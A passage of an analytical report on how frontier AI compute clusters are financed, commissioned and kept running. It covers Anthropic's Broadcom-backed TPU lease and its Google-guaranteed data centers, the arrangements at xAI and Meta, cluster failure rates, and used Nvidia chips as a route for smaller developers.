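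Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, provides a backstop, a promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom told investors that its exposure will grow as the racks go into service, shrink as Anthropic pays its rent, and never exceed $29 billion. Epoch AI calls this vendor-supported financing, because a supplier uses its own credit to help a customer buy its products. Broadcom gets the sale without lending the $30 billion itself, and lenders can rely on a company with a much longer financial record than Anthropic's.

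The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this as the most the backstop could be worth to investors, because the B lenders' higher rate also compensates them for waiting longest to be repaid.

But interest is a fairly small part of the bill when a developer has to repay the whole debt in five years. Anthropic would owe roughly $8 billion a year in equal installments, and raising the interest rate from 5.75% to 8.5% would increase the payments by only about 8%. The backstop probably helped Anthropic more by persuading investors to lend so much than by lowering its interest rate.

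Broadcom has also agreed to wait for some of the rent it is owed. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Anthropic subsidiary can cover up to $42 billion of the fees on a chip lease with notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

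### How investors paid for the buildings

At each of Anthropic's five data centers, a separate project company borrows the construction money, owns the building and leases it to Fluidstack, a neocloud, which leases the space to Anthropic. Google backs Fluidstack's rent, so lenders can rely on Google's credit if Fluidstack fails. Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, a study of these companies' finances, explains that without that backing, no lender would put hundreds of millions of dollars into a specialized building for a tenant only a few years old.

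The size of Google's guarantee varies by site. At Lake Mariner in New York and two other sites, it equals the project company's debt, which is less than half the rent Fluidstack owes over the lease. At River Bend in Louisiana, Google guarantees all the rent, with no disclosed limit. In return for its support at Lake Mariner, Google received the right to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf, which could give it about 14% of the company.

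Even with Google's support, the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suggests that investors are worried about construction delays and the limits on Google's guarantee. Refinancing is another risk, because most of the project companies will still owe 60 to 85% of what they borrowed when their debt falls due. New lenders will then reassess whether the tenants can pay.

### How xAI and Meta did it

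xAI used a vehicle much like Anthropic's. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was raising about $20 billion through a company that would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 and rent them to xAI for five years. Up to $12.5 billion would be debt, secured on the chips. Investors would put in the rest, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia. Broadcom pays only if Anthropic defaults, whereas Nvidia would put in cash at the start and could lose it before the lenders lost anything.

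Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 2's chips. But if the financing vehicle went ahead as planned and SpaceX hasn't since bought it out, the vehicle holds legal title to some of them.

Meta made the opposite choice at Hyperion, where it supplies the chips and shares ownership of the buildings. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture that would spend about $27 billion on buildings, power and cooling. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of the venture, and Meta 20%. If the $27 billion covers the 2,064 megawatts that Epoch AI projects for the end of 2029, it comes to about $13 billion per gigawatt, similar to the most expensive of Anthropic's five sites.

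Meta leases Hyperion for only four years at first, with options to extend. To reassure investors, Meta guaranteed part of the site's value for the first 16 years, so it may have to pay them if it leaves and the buildings have lost too much value. Moody's Ratings (2026) points out that a hyperscaler's decision to renew such a lease depends partly on whether it wants to invest in more hardware. Meta could therefore leave fairly early, but its partners can't easily remove it while it keeps renewing and paying.

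| Asset | Who holds title | What the developer has | Who reduces investors' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's TPUs | AI XPV Platform | A five-year lease | Broadcom, with a backstop |
| Anthropic's five data centers | The project companies | A lease from Fluidstack | Google, with rent guarantees |
| Some of xAI's chips | A special purpose vehicle | A five-year lease | Nvidia, as an investor |
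| Meta's Hyperion buildings | A joint venture, 20% Meta's | A renewable four-year lease | Meta, with a guarantee of their value |

Meta is closest to full ownership, since it owns its chips outright and has a stake in the building. Anthropic is much further from it, because it owns neither and relies on another company to run the site. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic calls this arrangement "Anthropic Direct".

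### When a lender could take the cluster back

A lease protects a developer better than a standard cloud contract like AWS's, which the provider can end for any reason. The owner of leased chips normally can't interfere with the developer's use of them as long as the developer pays and keeps to the other terms, which usually cover things such as insurance, maintenance and insolvency.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, but it may prefer to charge more first. Broadcom has separately agreed to accept notes as rent, and the interest rate rises to 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period". This suggests that some breaches would make Anthropic's computing more expensive without cutting it off.

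Seizing the racks would also be awkward because they are in halls that Fluidstack leases from other companies, and a buyer would need those halls or another site with enough power. The credit rating agency KBRA argues that lenders should ask whether customers would still pay an attractive price for the chips after the first contract, as well as whether the chips still work. In its analysis of chip-backed debt, KBRA also considers whether another company could take over as operator. Lenders would therefore usually do better to keep the cluster running, for Anthropic on new terms or for another tenant. If Anthropic filed for bankruptcy, US law would normally stop lenders from seizing anything for a while, probably giving the company months to negotiate.

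Anthropic could also run into trouble without missing a payment. If Fluidstack defaulted during the first six years at Lake Mariner or either of the sites with a similar guarantee, Google would have to take over the lease. Anthropic would then depend on a competitor for its building, although Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic and would lose money if Anthropic failed.

A developer that rents computing power can protect itself against its provider's insolvency by negotiating the right to take over the provider's lease. Microsoft did so at a Texas site where it rents computing power from the neocloud Nscale. If Nscale becomes insolvent, Microsoft may take its place as tenant within 30 days.

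### Whether lenders could act for safety reasons

Published accounts of Broadcom's and Google's rights cover missed payments and other defaults, not what Anthropic's models do. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts it filed, so they may still contain a safety clause. If they don't, a lender that believed a model was dangerous would probably have no right to switch off the cluster.

A safety problem could still lead to a default. Leases often require the tenant to obey the law, so operating the cluster illegally might count as a breach. The developer might also lose so many customers after an accident that it could no longer pay its rent. In either case, the lender would be responding to a broken contract, possibly long after the danger became clear.

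Lenders might have more control over money they have not yet paid out. If Epoch AI's schedule is right, in summer 2027 investors will still hold about $10 billion of the $34.5 billion. They could withhold it if Anthropic failed to meet a condition of the loan. That would delay new racks, but installed racks would keep running.

Lenders also have a strong financial reason not to shut down the cluster, since doing so would cut off the revenue that pays them. Broadcom could also owe up to $29 billion. In *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, Cape Fear Advisors points out that several companies have more than one role in the deal. Broadcom designs the chips and guarantees the debt, while Google sells the chips and holds shares in Anthropic, so both would lose in more than one way if Anthropic had to stop work. New lenders could demand a right to halt unsafe work, but they would lose money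 whenever they used it.

### Whether a weaker developer could raise the money

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Much of Anthropic's financing came together before its revenue surged, and investors lent $4.5 billion for the TPUs without Broadcom's support. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* also supports this view. It describes a later financing of Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, nearly twice the size of the first. This deal looks like the completed version of the $60 billion plan Chang described, for which Anthropic had offered Blackstone a total return of more than 10%.

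The market would have to grow much more to meet the companies' plans. According to Apollo (2026), the Broadcom platform is meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost up to about $700 billion. Epoch AI limits its conclusion to the near term, and one company's success doesn't establish that lenders would provide 20 times as much.

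Anthropic is also an unusually attractive borrower. Its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, five times the rate at the end of 2025. But lenders have reason to be careful, because its computing bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Most developers could not afford the payments. Chips like Anthropic's would cost about $8 billion a year per gigawatt. Fluidstack's rent at Lake Mariner is equivalent to $1.8 billion a year per gigawatt, and power at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add around $600 million. The total is more than $10 billion a year per gigawatt, or about $1 billion for a 100-megawatt cluster, before staff, repairs and Fluidstack's fees. That is somewhat less than the roughly $13 billion that OpenAI reportedly paid for each gigawatt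 of cloud capacity in 2025. But a developer with $200 million of revenue could not pay $1 billion a year unless investors kept covering its losses, and a lower interest rate would make little difference.

Riskier borrowers have been able to raise money, but investors have already turned some projects away. Debt from data center companies and neoclouds without an investment-grade rating grew from $107 billion to $125 billion in less than two months. Octus, a credit research company, reports that a planned bond for the Elk Grove data center was withdrawn because of weak demand.

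A large customer can leave too. Poolside, a much smaller AI developer than Anthropic, planned a 2-gigawatt campus in Texas with CoreWeave as the main tenant. Measured AI reports that CoreWeave withdrew after Poolside failed to get the first cluster running by the deadline.

A supplier's guarantee could solve the credit problem, but only if the supplier has a reason to give one. Broadcom and Google gave theirs to put more TPUs into service, and a small developer would bring them fewer sales and a greater risk of default. A developer with strong revenue can eventually do without a guarantor. Anthropic has since leased a Kentucky campus from TeraWulf for about $19 billion over 20 years without Google's support.

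Financing would almost certainly constrain a developer that had just lost its cloud provider and the revenue that lenders expect to cover its future rent. If the provider was Google, the developer would also lose its most likely guarantor for new TPU sites. Google's existing guarantees would presumably remain in force, because it owes them to the project companies and their lenders.

A developer with several billion dollars in cash could still pay for a modest cluster itself. New investors might also help fund one if they thought the cutoff was a commercial dispute that the developer could survive. But the developer could persuade them much more easily before a cutoff, while it still had customers and revenue.

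## The skills needed to start and run a large cluster

A developer with chips, power and a building still has to make thousands of machines work as one computer. Commissioning, the testing and repair that turn newly installed racks into a reliable cluster, probably takes an experienced team several weeks for each large batch and a new team several months. After that, something in a frontier-scale cluster breaks every few hours or even minutes. A cloud provider handles most of the hardware testing and repair for its customers, so a developer that leaves the cloud has to hire people to do it or pay another company.

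### Commissioning from power to the first long job

Commissioning starts with power and cooling, ideally before the chips arrive. Engineers run electric heaters in place of servers, then switch off a power feed or a pump to see whether the backup takes over. They look for leaks, badly set breakers and control software that reacts too slowly. At a large site this usually takes weeks, and a builder in a hurry may be tempted to cut it short.

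Next, technicians burn in the new chips, running them hard for days so that weak ones fail before they can interrupt real work. RDP's *Burn-In and Validation for GPU Clusters*, a vendor's guide, recommends three to seven days, because an unusually large share of faults appear in the first days or weeks of heavy use. The neocloud Crusoe puts each server through up to 30 tests, which *Healthy by design* (Akesson and Volta, 2026) describes in detail. Some chips don't start. Others work under a light load and fail only when they get hot or when the load changes suddenly, so one test raises and lowers the load 20 times.

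Technicians then check the cabling and network. A damaged cable or a wrong setting can slow a link without breaking it, which a simple connection test would miss. Crusoe first tests communication inside each server and then between servers. If only the second test fails, the fault is probably in the network. On AMD machines, when the link between servers A and B fails, the software tests A with C to find out whether A or B is faulty.

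The next tests cover collective communication, in which many chips combine their results, as they do after every training step. One slow link can delay all of them. NVIDIA describes a cluster whose servers looked healthy individually but which trained 31% slower than expected when 512 GPUs worked together. Raising one network setting from 1 to 4 closed most of the gap.

Storage needs its own tests because a machine with a slow drive can pass every chip test and then stall training whenever the job saves a checkpoint. Finally, the team runs a long training job, which can expose problems that the separate tests missed. At one site, the training software could not find a file describing the network's layout, though the file was on the machines, so training ran 13 to 53% slower than it should have, with no error message.

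These mistakes are common even among professional operators. NVIDIA routinely finds that its partners' clusters train 8 to 12% slower than its own reference systems with identical hardware. A 10% shortfall would waste nearly $400 million of equipment, based on the earlier estimate of $3.8 billion for 100 megawatts.

The stages overlap because racks arrive in batches. A newcomer will probably take longer than xAI's 19 days from first rack to first training, or the hyperscalers' month for Vera Rubin racks, mostly because it will be slower to find the cause of each failure.

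### Why failures grow with size

Most large training jobs are synchronous, meaning all the chips must finish a step before any can start the next, so one failed chip stops the whole job. If each chip causes an interruption once every *M* hours on average, independently of the others, a job on *N* chips will stop about once every *M/N* hours.

Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). That is one every 3.1 hours, or one per chip every 50,700 hours (nearly six years). A job on 100,000 equally reliable chips would stop about every 30 minutes.

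Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 47% of those interruptions, and the network, other server parts and software caused many of the rest. The GPU and memory faults occurred about once per 107,000 chip-hours. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a similar range for GPU failures, 80,000 to 100,000 hours.

The formula is only approximate because failures aren't fully independent. Akesson and Volta cite production figures of 47 days between failures with 8 GPUs, 8 hours with 1,024 and 1.8 hours with 16,384. Scaling up from the 8-GPU figure predicts about 9 hours for 1,024 GPUs, which is close, but only 33 minutes for 16,384. A few bad machines can cause many of the failures, so removing them helps a lot. A failed switch or power line can also stop thousands of healthy GPUs at once.

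In a newer paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Meta engineers Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 40% below the Llama 3 rate. Yet they estimate that a 100,000-GPU job would fail every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often as the smaller job's rate implies. Such a job has to span several buildings, and the extra network equipment may explain part of the difference.

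| Basis for the estimate | Time between failures with 100,000 GPUs | Time left for training if each recovery takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 rate | 30 minutes | 67% |
| Rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 50 minutes | 80% |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 44% |

Even these percentages are optimistic, because they leave out the work the cluster must repeat after returning to its last checkpoint.

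### Finding faults and restarting

Large jobs also take longer to restart. Meta needed 17 seconds to set up the connections among 16,000 GPUs, but about 200 seconds among 98,000. To avoid stopping every chip, Salpekar and colleagues divided a cluster of 98,000 H100s into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When one group fails, the other 11 keep training. This cut the time during which all training stops from 10 minutes to three, which would raise the share of time available for training from 44% to 80%.

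Meta could run this experiment at full size only once, and briefly. It tested the effect on the finished model's quality with just 256 GPUs and found no significant loss. The method looks promising, but a short test can't show how it would perform over months.

ByteDance has a longer record at a smaller scale. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training. The company keeps spare machines ready and can save a checkpoint after every step with less than 1% slowdown. If it can't quickly tell which machine is at fault, it removes a group of about eight, even though only one or two are usually broken.

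That job had 175 recorded incidents, 20 of which were deliberate changes to code or data. The other 155 averaged about one every 14 hours, compared with one every five hours at the Llama 3 rate. The two companies may count incidents differently, but the gap suggests that good operators can have considerably fewer incidents than a simple calculation from that rate would predict.

Silent errors, in which a chip calculates wrongly without reporting a fault, take the most expertise to diagnose. Meta traced 37 interruptions from silent and related numerical errors to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. ByteDance found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults. ByteDance recovered from common GPU software errors in 93 seconds on average, but needed 71 minutes when a calculation produced an invalid number.

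A new owner can't simply copy one company's methods. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 ByteDance jobs but 73% in a study with 256 GPUs. This variation makes it hard to predict how many spare machines an owner needs. According to *FailBench* (2026), nobody had published a comparison of the main recovery methods on the same cluster. Newer hardware can also be less reliable. *Leto* cites a finding that H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s.

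Developers that choose an unfamiliar chip to avoid waiting for Nvidia's may need even more experts. *SIGMA* (2025), a study of training on a new type of accelerator, describes frequent failures that often required specialists to read logs by hand. A six-hour recovery on 2,048 accelerators wasted more than 12,000 accelerator-hours.

Failures are much easier to manage on a small cluster. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on 1,000 GPUs would stop about once every two days. If nobody noticed for eight hours each time, the job would lose roughly 15% of its training time, which is wasteful but tolerable. With 100,000 GPUs, the owner needs automatic recovery because the next failure could come before an engineer had diagnosed the first.

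### What went wrong at Colossus 1

SpaceX planned to train its most advanced models across Colossus 1 and two other campuses, but had trouble connecting them. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, attributes this partly to latency, the delay before data arrives. The other campuses were more than 10 miles away, and Colossus 1's aging network made the delays worse. SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

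Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site uses a mix of H100s, H200s and newer B200s, while xAI built its other campuses more uniformly around Blackwell chips like the B200. In a synchronous job, the faster chips sit idle until the slower ones finish, unless engineers give the slower chips less work.

Distance alone didn't necessarily rule out the plan. Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel 10 miles through fiber, and a step in Meta's large test took about 20 seconds. Meta kept the most frequent exchanges inside a building and let the groups combine results less often. The test suggests that better software might have solved part of SpaceX's problem, but it doesn't prove that the method would work across Memphis, because Meta's buildings were close together.

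Tom's Hardware cites a reported utilization figure of 11% for xAI's GPUs, compared with at least 40% at Meta and Google. The number is second-hand and deserves little weight. Utilization usually compares the calculations a job performs with the chips' theoretical maximum, which no real job reaches, so 11% doesn't mean that 89% of the chips were switched off. For comparison, ByteDance reached 55% on 12,288 GPUs.

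SpaceX gave a more favorable account in its stock market filing, quoted by Glitchwire, saying that it had enough capacity for its own models and its contracts with other developers. Fortune (2026) offered another explanation, that Grok had too few paying users to fill Colossus 1. xAI had also moved its training to Colossus 2 before leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

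These explanations are compatible. A company with a newer, more uniform cluster had little reason to spend its engineers' time connecting an older one to it, especially when a customer would pay to use the whole older cluster. The technical problems made Colossus 1 poorly suited to being part of a three-campus training cluster, but Anthropic could still use it as a separate cluster.

SpaceX's data centers also had simpler problems with power. The first two opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment that other large operators install, according to 杨's *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. One broken part could stop an entire cluster. Early power failures halted researchers' projects for hours and destroyed some training progress.

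In September 2026, construction work accidentally affected a power line in Memphis, causing an outage that took some Grok models offline and disrupted SpaceXAI customers including Anthropic and Google (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). New managers now require fuller testing before a site opens, and more backup power and cooling. xAI's famous 122-day build therefore seems to have left out some work that the company had to do later.

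### How scarce the people are

Building and running a large cluster requires skills from many trades. xAI advertised for a director of data center operations responsible for civil works, power generation, liquid cooling, control systems and fiber networks, from design through commissioning to daily operation. Few people have done all of this at the scale of hundreds of megawatts, and the largest developers hire them from one another. Chris Malone, a former Meta executive, now leads OpenAI's data center construction, according to The Information.

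SpaceX lost several such people in the summer of 2026. After Musk replaced the head of the data center team in late June, the managers responsible for physical infrastructure, security and purchasing left, 杨 reports. One site engineer went to OpenAI, and a data center designer now works for Anthropic. SpaceX asked its rocket and satellite engineers to volunteer for rotations of six to eight weeks. More than 1,300 volunteered, and over 300 joined within a month.

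That response suggests that good engineers from other industries can learn much of the work, though few developers can borrow engineers from a rocket company. Construction doesn't appear to have suffered much. In November, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction and thought SpaceX might be the fastest data center builder in the world. It will take longer to tell whether the new sites are also more reliable.

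Smaller developers can buy much of the expertise. The AI startup Imbue used a small team to set up its own cluster from bare machines and train a 70-billion-parameter model within a few months. Imbue writes in *From bare metal to a 70B model* that it couldn't have done the work without Dell, Nvidia, the neocloud Voltage Park and the data center company H5. Server makers can test racks before delivery, contractors can install power and cooling, and a neocloud can operate the finished site. Nvidia and AMD both publish testing methods, and AMD's *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* describes an automated sequence of tests that runs from individual chips to collective communication.

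Software already does much of the routine repair. At ByteDance, automatically removing faulty machines and then restarting resolved 73% of the incidents in the 9,600-GPU job. Most of this automation is conventional, but Wan and colleagues also describe an earlier system by Hu and colleagues that uses a language model to read error logs, and note that reading logs alone often misses failures that produce no clear message.

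AI agents could probably do much more. Fixing many of the faults in NVIDIA's cases meant reading performance data, comparing settings and changing a line of configuration, which suits a coding agent with access to the cluster. Agents could also write new tests after each failure. They would help less with leaking pipes and damaged cables, so an owner will still need technicians on site.

A developer cut off by its cloud provider would already have engineers who know how to save checkpoints and restart training, because cloud customers usually manage their own jobs. Those engineers would be less likely to know how to test a substation, balance a cooling system or replace thousands of network parts. Hiring a contractor would be the quickest remedy, if one were available and willing to work for the developer.

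## Older and second-hand chips as a route for smaller developers

A smaller developer can avoid the wait for new Nvidia chips by buying ones that another company has already used. The main used chips on sale are the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020. A few thousand of them would let a developer run and adapt existing models without a cloud provider, but not train one that competes with today's best. The shortage of new chips has also kept used ones expensive, so they can cost more than new ones for the same computing power.

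### Who sells used chips

Sellers of used chips include dealers, data center operators replacing old machines, and firms that dispose of other companies' equipment. In July 2026, the procurement company Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that buyers had asked for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. The company did not say how many of these requests it had filled.

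One of the larger public offers appeared on eBay in October. A vendor called Core 4 Solutions listed 9,600 A100s, with servers and racks, for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. That is about $6,200 per A100.

The companies with the most old chips have little reason to sell them. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that CoreWeave still has about 249,000 GPUs added in 2023 and 2024, nearly all H100s or the similar H200s. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave will retire none of its chips in 2026 because customers still want them. Tom's Hardware reports in *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* that CoreWeave has even signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029.

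Some chips are also traded illegally. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips, new or used, equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of US export controls.

### What the shortage has done to prices

Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (April 2026) puts used H100s at $25,000 to $30,000 and A100s at $10,000 to $15,000. Barkr's index of resale prices reached a record in March, 18% above its level in July 2024. The index combines completed sales with advertised prices and adjusts for differences between models. Barkr also sells valuations to lenders who accept GPUs as collateral, so it has an interest in the market looking stable.

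Other figures are mostly asking prices. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of a trading platform, shows $25,860 for an H100 and $9,490 for an 80-gigabyte A100. Hashrate Index (2026) found A100s listed at $7,800 to $18,900 early in the year, depending on the version. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions about the whole market without data on completed sales. The low eBay price could mean that A100s became cheaper during 2026, or only that a seller with 9,600 of them had to offer a discount.

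Rents are better documented and show the effect of the shortage more clearly. H100 rents fell by 60 to 70% between early 2024 and early 2026, and Barkr expected the lower prices to last. But on Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in May, the company's finance chief said H100 rents had risen 20% since the start of the year and A100 cloud prices nearly 15%. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

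정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) reports that one index of H100 rental prices rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September, apparently because companies could not get enough newer chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The two October measures use different methods, but the gap between them is a reason to be careful with asking prices for used chips too.

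High rental rates help explain high resale prices. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 worth $27,500 would earn back its price in about 14 months of continuous rental, before electricity and other costs. An owner who can find renters would therefore want a high price to sell.

Prices for older chips could fall quickly if supply catches up. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that each new generation lowers the value of old chips, and that a glut can make prices collapse instead of declining gradually. Nvidia expects the shortage to last until at least January 2028, so a collapse before then seems unlikely. A developer that buys now still risks owning chips worth much less in two years, which matters most if it borrowed against them.

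### What 100,000 H100-equivalents would take

An A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 about 1,979 trillion. Matching 100,000 H100s therefore takes about 317,000 A100s. The table compares them with new GB200s, the chips in Colossus 2.

| | Used A100s | Used H100s | New GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 317,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Rated power of the chips | 127 MW | 70 MW | 48 MW |
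| IT power | 267 MW | 147 MW | 83 MW |
| Approximate cost | $3.2 to $4.8 billion | $2.5 to $3.0 billion | $2.3 billion |

The IT power figures are based on Epoch AI's estimates of 1,472 watts per H100 and 2,080 watts per GB200-type chip. They assume that A100 servers have the same overheads as H100 servers. The prices for used chips come from Barkr. The GB200 price comes from the earlier estimate for Colossus 2 and includes networking, which a buyer of used chips may have to pay for separately.

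Carmen Li, Compute Exchange's chief executive, told SiliconANGLE that used hardware is often "the fastest and most economical path" to more capacity. It may well be the fastest, since the chips already exist, but it is economical only for a buyer who finds a bargain. At the eBay price, 317,000 A100s would cost about $2 billion, but the buyer would need 33 lots the size of the one on eBay. Electricity for the A100s, excluding cooling, would also cost about $80 million more a year than for the GB200s at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

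The A100 can compare even worse in training. It handles 8-bit whole numbers but not the 8-bit floating-point numbers that some developers now use to train models. In 16-bit training, it does about a third of an H100's work. To match H100s training at 8 bits, a developer could need up to twice as many A100s as to match them at 16 bits, or more than 600,000.

The A100 does better at generating text, where speed often depends mainly on how fast a chip can read the model from memory. An 80-gigabyte A100 reads about 2 terabytes a second and an H100 about 3.35, so the A100 may generate text at around 60% of the H100's speed. At Barkr's prices, the A100 costs less than half as much, which helps explain why cloud customers still rent A100s.

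Networking is harder with A100s because there are more machines to connect. At the usual eight GPUs per server, 317,000 A100s would fill about 39,600 servers, compared with 12,500 for the H100s. Meta's experiment used 100,000 GPUs, less than a third as many, and the A100s would have to exchange results over older, slower links.

Failures would be the biggest obstacle to using all of them for one training job. If each A100 caused interruptions as often as the H100s in Meta's Llama 3 run, the job would stop about every 10 minutes. Meta's ordinary recovery also took about 10 minutes, so the cluster would make almost no progress. The A100's lower rate of memory errors would help, but the cluster would still have three times as many servers and cables that could fail.

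It is unclear how much a chip's age adds to this. An unnamed Google architect estimated in 2024 that data center GPUs last one to three years, while Nvidia's finance chief has said that six-year-old A100s still run at full utilization, according to Tom's Hardware. Microsoft kept machines with Nvidia's older V100 chip in service for about seven and a half years.

A used chip may have little or no warranty left, so the buyer has to test it on arrival and keep spares. If 5% of 9,600 A100s failed each year, replacing them would cost about $3 million annually at the eBay price. Complete servers are easier to resell than loose cards, which need a compatible machine. Barkr found that eight-GPU servers sold about four times faster.

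### What 9,600 A100s could do

The eBay lot is a more realistic purchase for a smaller developer. It has the computing power of about 3,000 H100s and would need about 8 megawatts of IT power, or 10 to 12 megawatts for the whole site. That is small enough to avoid the longest waits for a grid connection. Each rack would draw about 27 kilowatts, less than the 50 to 120 that Barkr gives for GPU clusters, so an older air-cooled hall might suit them.

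The calculations below use standard approximations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. The training times assume that the chips run at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed.

| Task | Operations | Time on the A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Match 90 days of training on all of Colossus 2 | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 90 years |
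| Match 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 run | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10 months |
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 29 hours, using 32 chips |
| Generate 1 million tokens with that model | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | About 8 minutes, using 8 chips |

The cluster is far too small to train a current frontier model. Frontier developers rarely publish how much computing a model took, and they don't necessarily use a whole site for one run, so the Colossus 2 figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. But even 100,000 used H100s would perform only about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, an eleventh of the Colossus 2 figure.

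Smaller developers can readily use older chips for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. The main constraint is memory. Adjusting every parameter of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.1 terabytes, which requires at least 14 A100s with 80 gigabytes each, and more in practice. Methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need much less memory.

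Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, takes more computing because the model must generate many attempts. If each eight-GPU server produced 2,000 tokens a second, about a tenth of what its arithmetic speed would allow, the whole cluster could generate a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens, in just over an hour. A small developer could do serious work on an open-weight model with this equipment, though a frontier developer could run far more experiments.

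Running a finished model is the easiest task. At 16 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, so one server can hold it with plenty of room for users' conversations. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits needs about a terabyte, which takes two A100 servers. One server with eight 141-gigabyte H200s could barely hold it. Barkr says the H200's extra memory can make a used one worth twice as much as an H100, although Stoa shows a difference of less than a third.

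If each server ran the 70-billion-parameter model at 2,000 tokens a second, 1,200 servers would generate about 200 billion tokens a day. That could keep a product with many users running after a cloud cutoff, if the developer had a copy of its model and the model was small enough.

### Why small clusters can do more over time

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, matched or beat the largest Llama 3 model on most of the tests it published. By the same approximation, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a ninth of what Meta's cluster performed in those 54 days. Much of the saving comes from V3 using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

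The 9,600 A100s could perform that many operations in about a month. An actual training run would probably take two or three times as long, because DeepSeek used 8-bit floating-point training and designed its software for newer chips. Still, a buyer who could spend $60 million on the hardware and also afford to house and staff it could probably train a model in 2027 that would have been among the best open-weight models in 2025.

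Better software also increases the output of existing chips. Nvidia said in May that software improvements had raised the GB300's output 2.7-fold in six months and cut the cost per token by 60%. Owners of A100s will probably gain less, because engineers concentrate on newer chips and Nvidia will eventually stop supporting old ones.

Some of the fall in costs comes from new hardware, and a developer with old chips doesn't get those savings. NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times as much throughput per megawatt as the GB300's generation. Even if the usual gain is much smaller, a company selling access to a model on A100s will struggle to compete on price. But a developer that mainly wants independence from cloud companies may find A100s useful long after they stop being profitable.

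If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a developer that owned 9,600 A100s could use them three years from now to do what takes about 24,000 H100s today. If 5% of the chips failed each year and were not replaced, the rest could still do what takes about 21,000 H100s today. The developer would not catch up with frontier developers, which would benefit from the same improvements and have far more chips. But even if a cloud company refused to rent to it, it could use its own machines for work that now takes 24,000 H100s.

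## What an owner still needs from its suppliers

A developer that owns its cluster still depends on other companies for electricity, cooling, spare parts and software updates. Without electricity or cooling, the machines stop within minutes or hours. The chip vendor has much less power over the cluster. There is no public evidence that Nvidia can switch off a GPU it has sold. If Nvidia withheld parts and updates, more than three-quarters of the GPUs in a 100,000-GPU cluster would probably still work three years later.

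### What happens when each supply stops

| What the owner receives | If it stops | When the owner feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity or fuel | The chips shut down once batteries and spare generators run out | Within minutes or hours |
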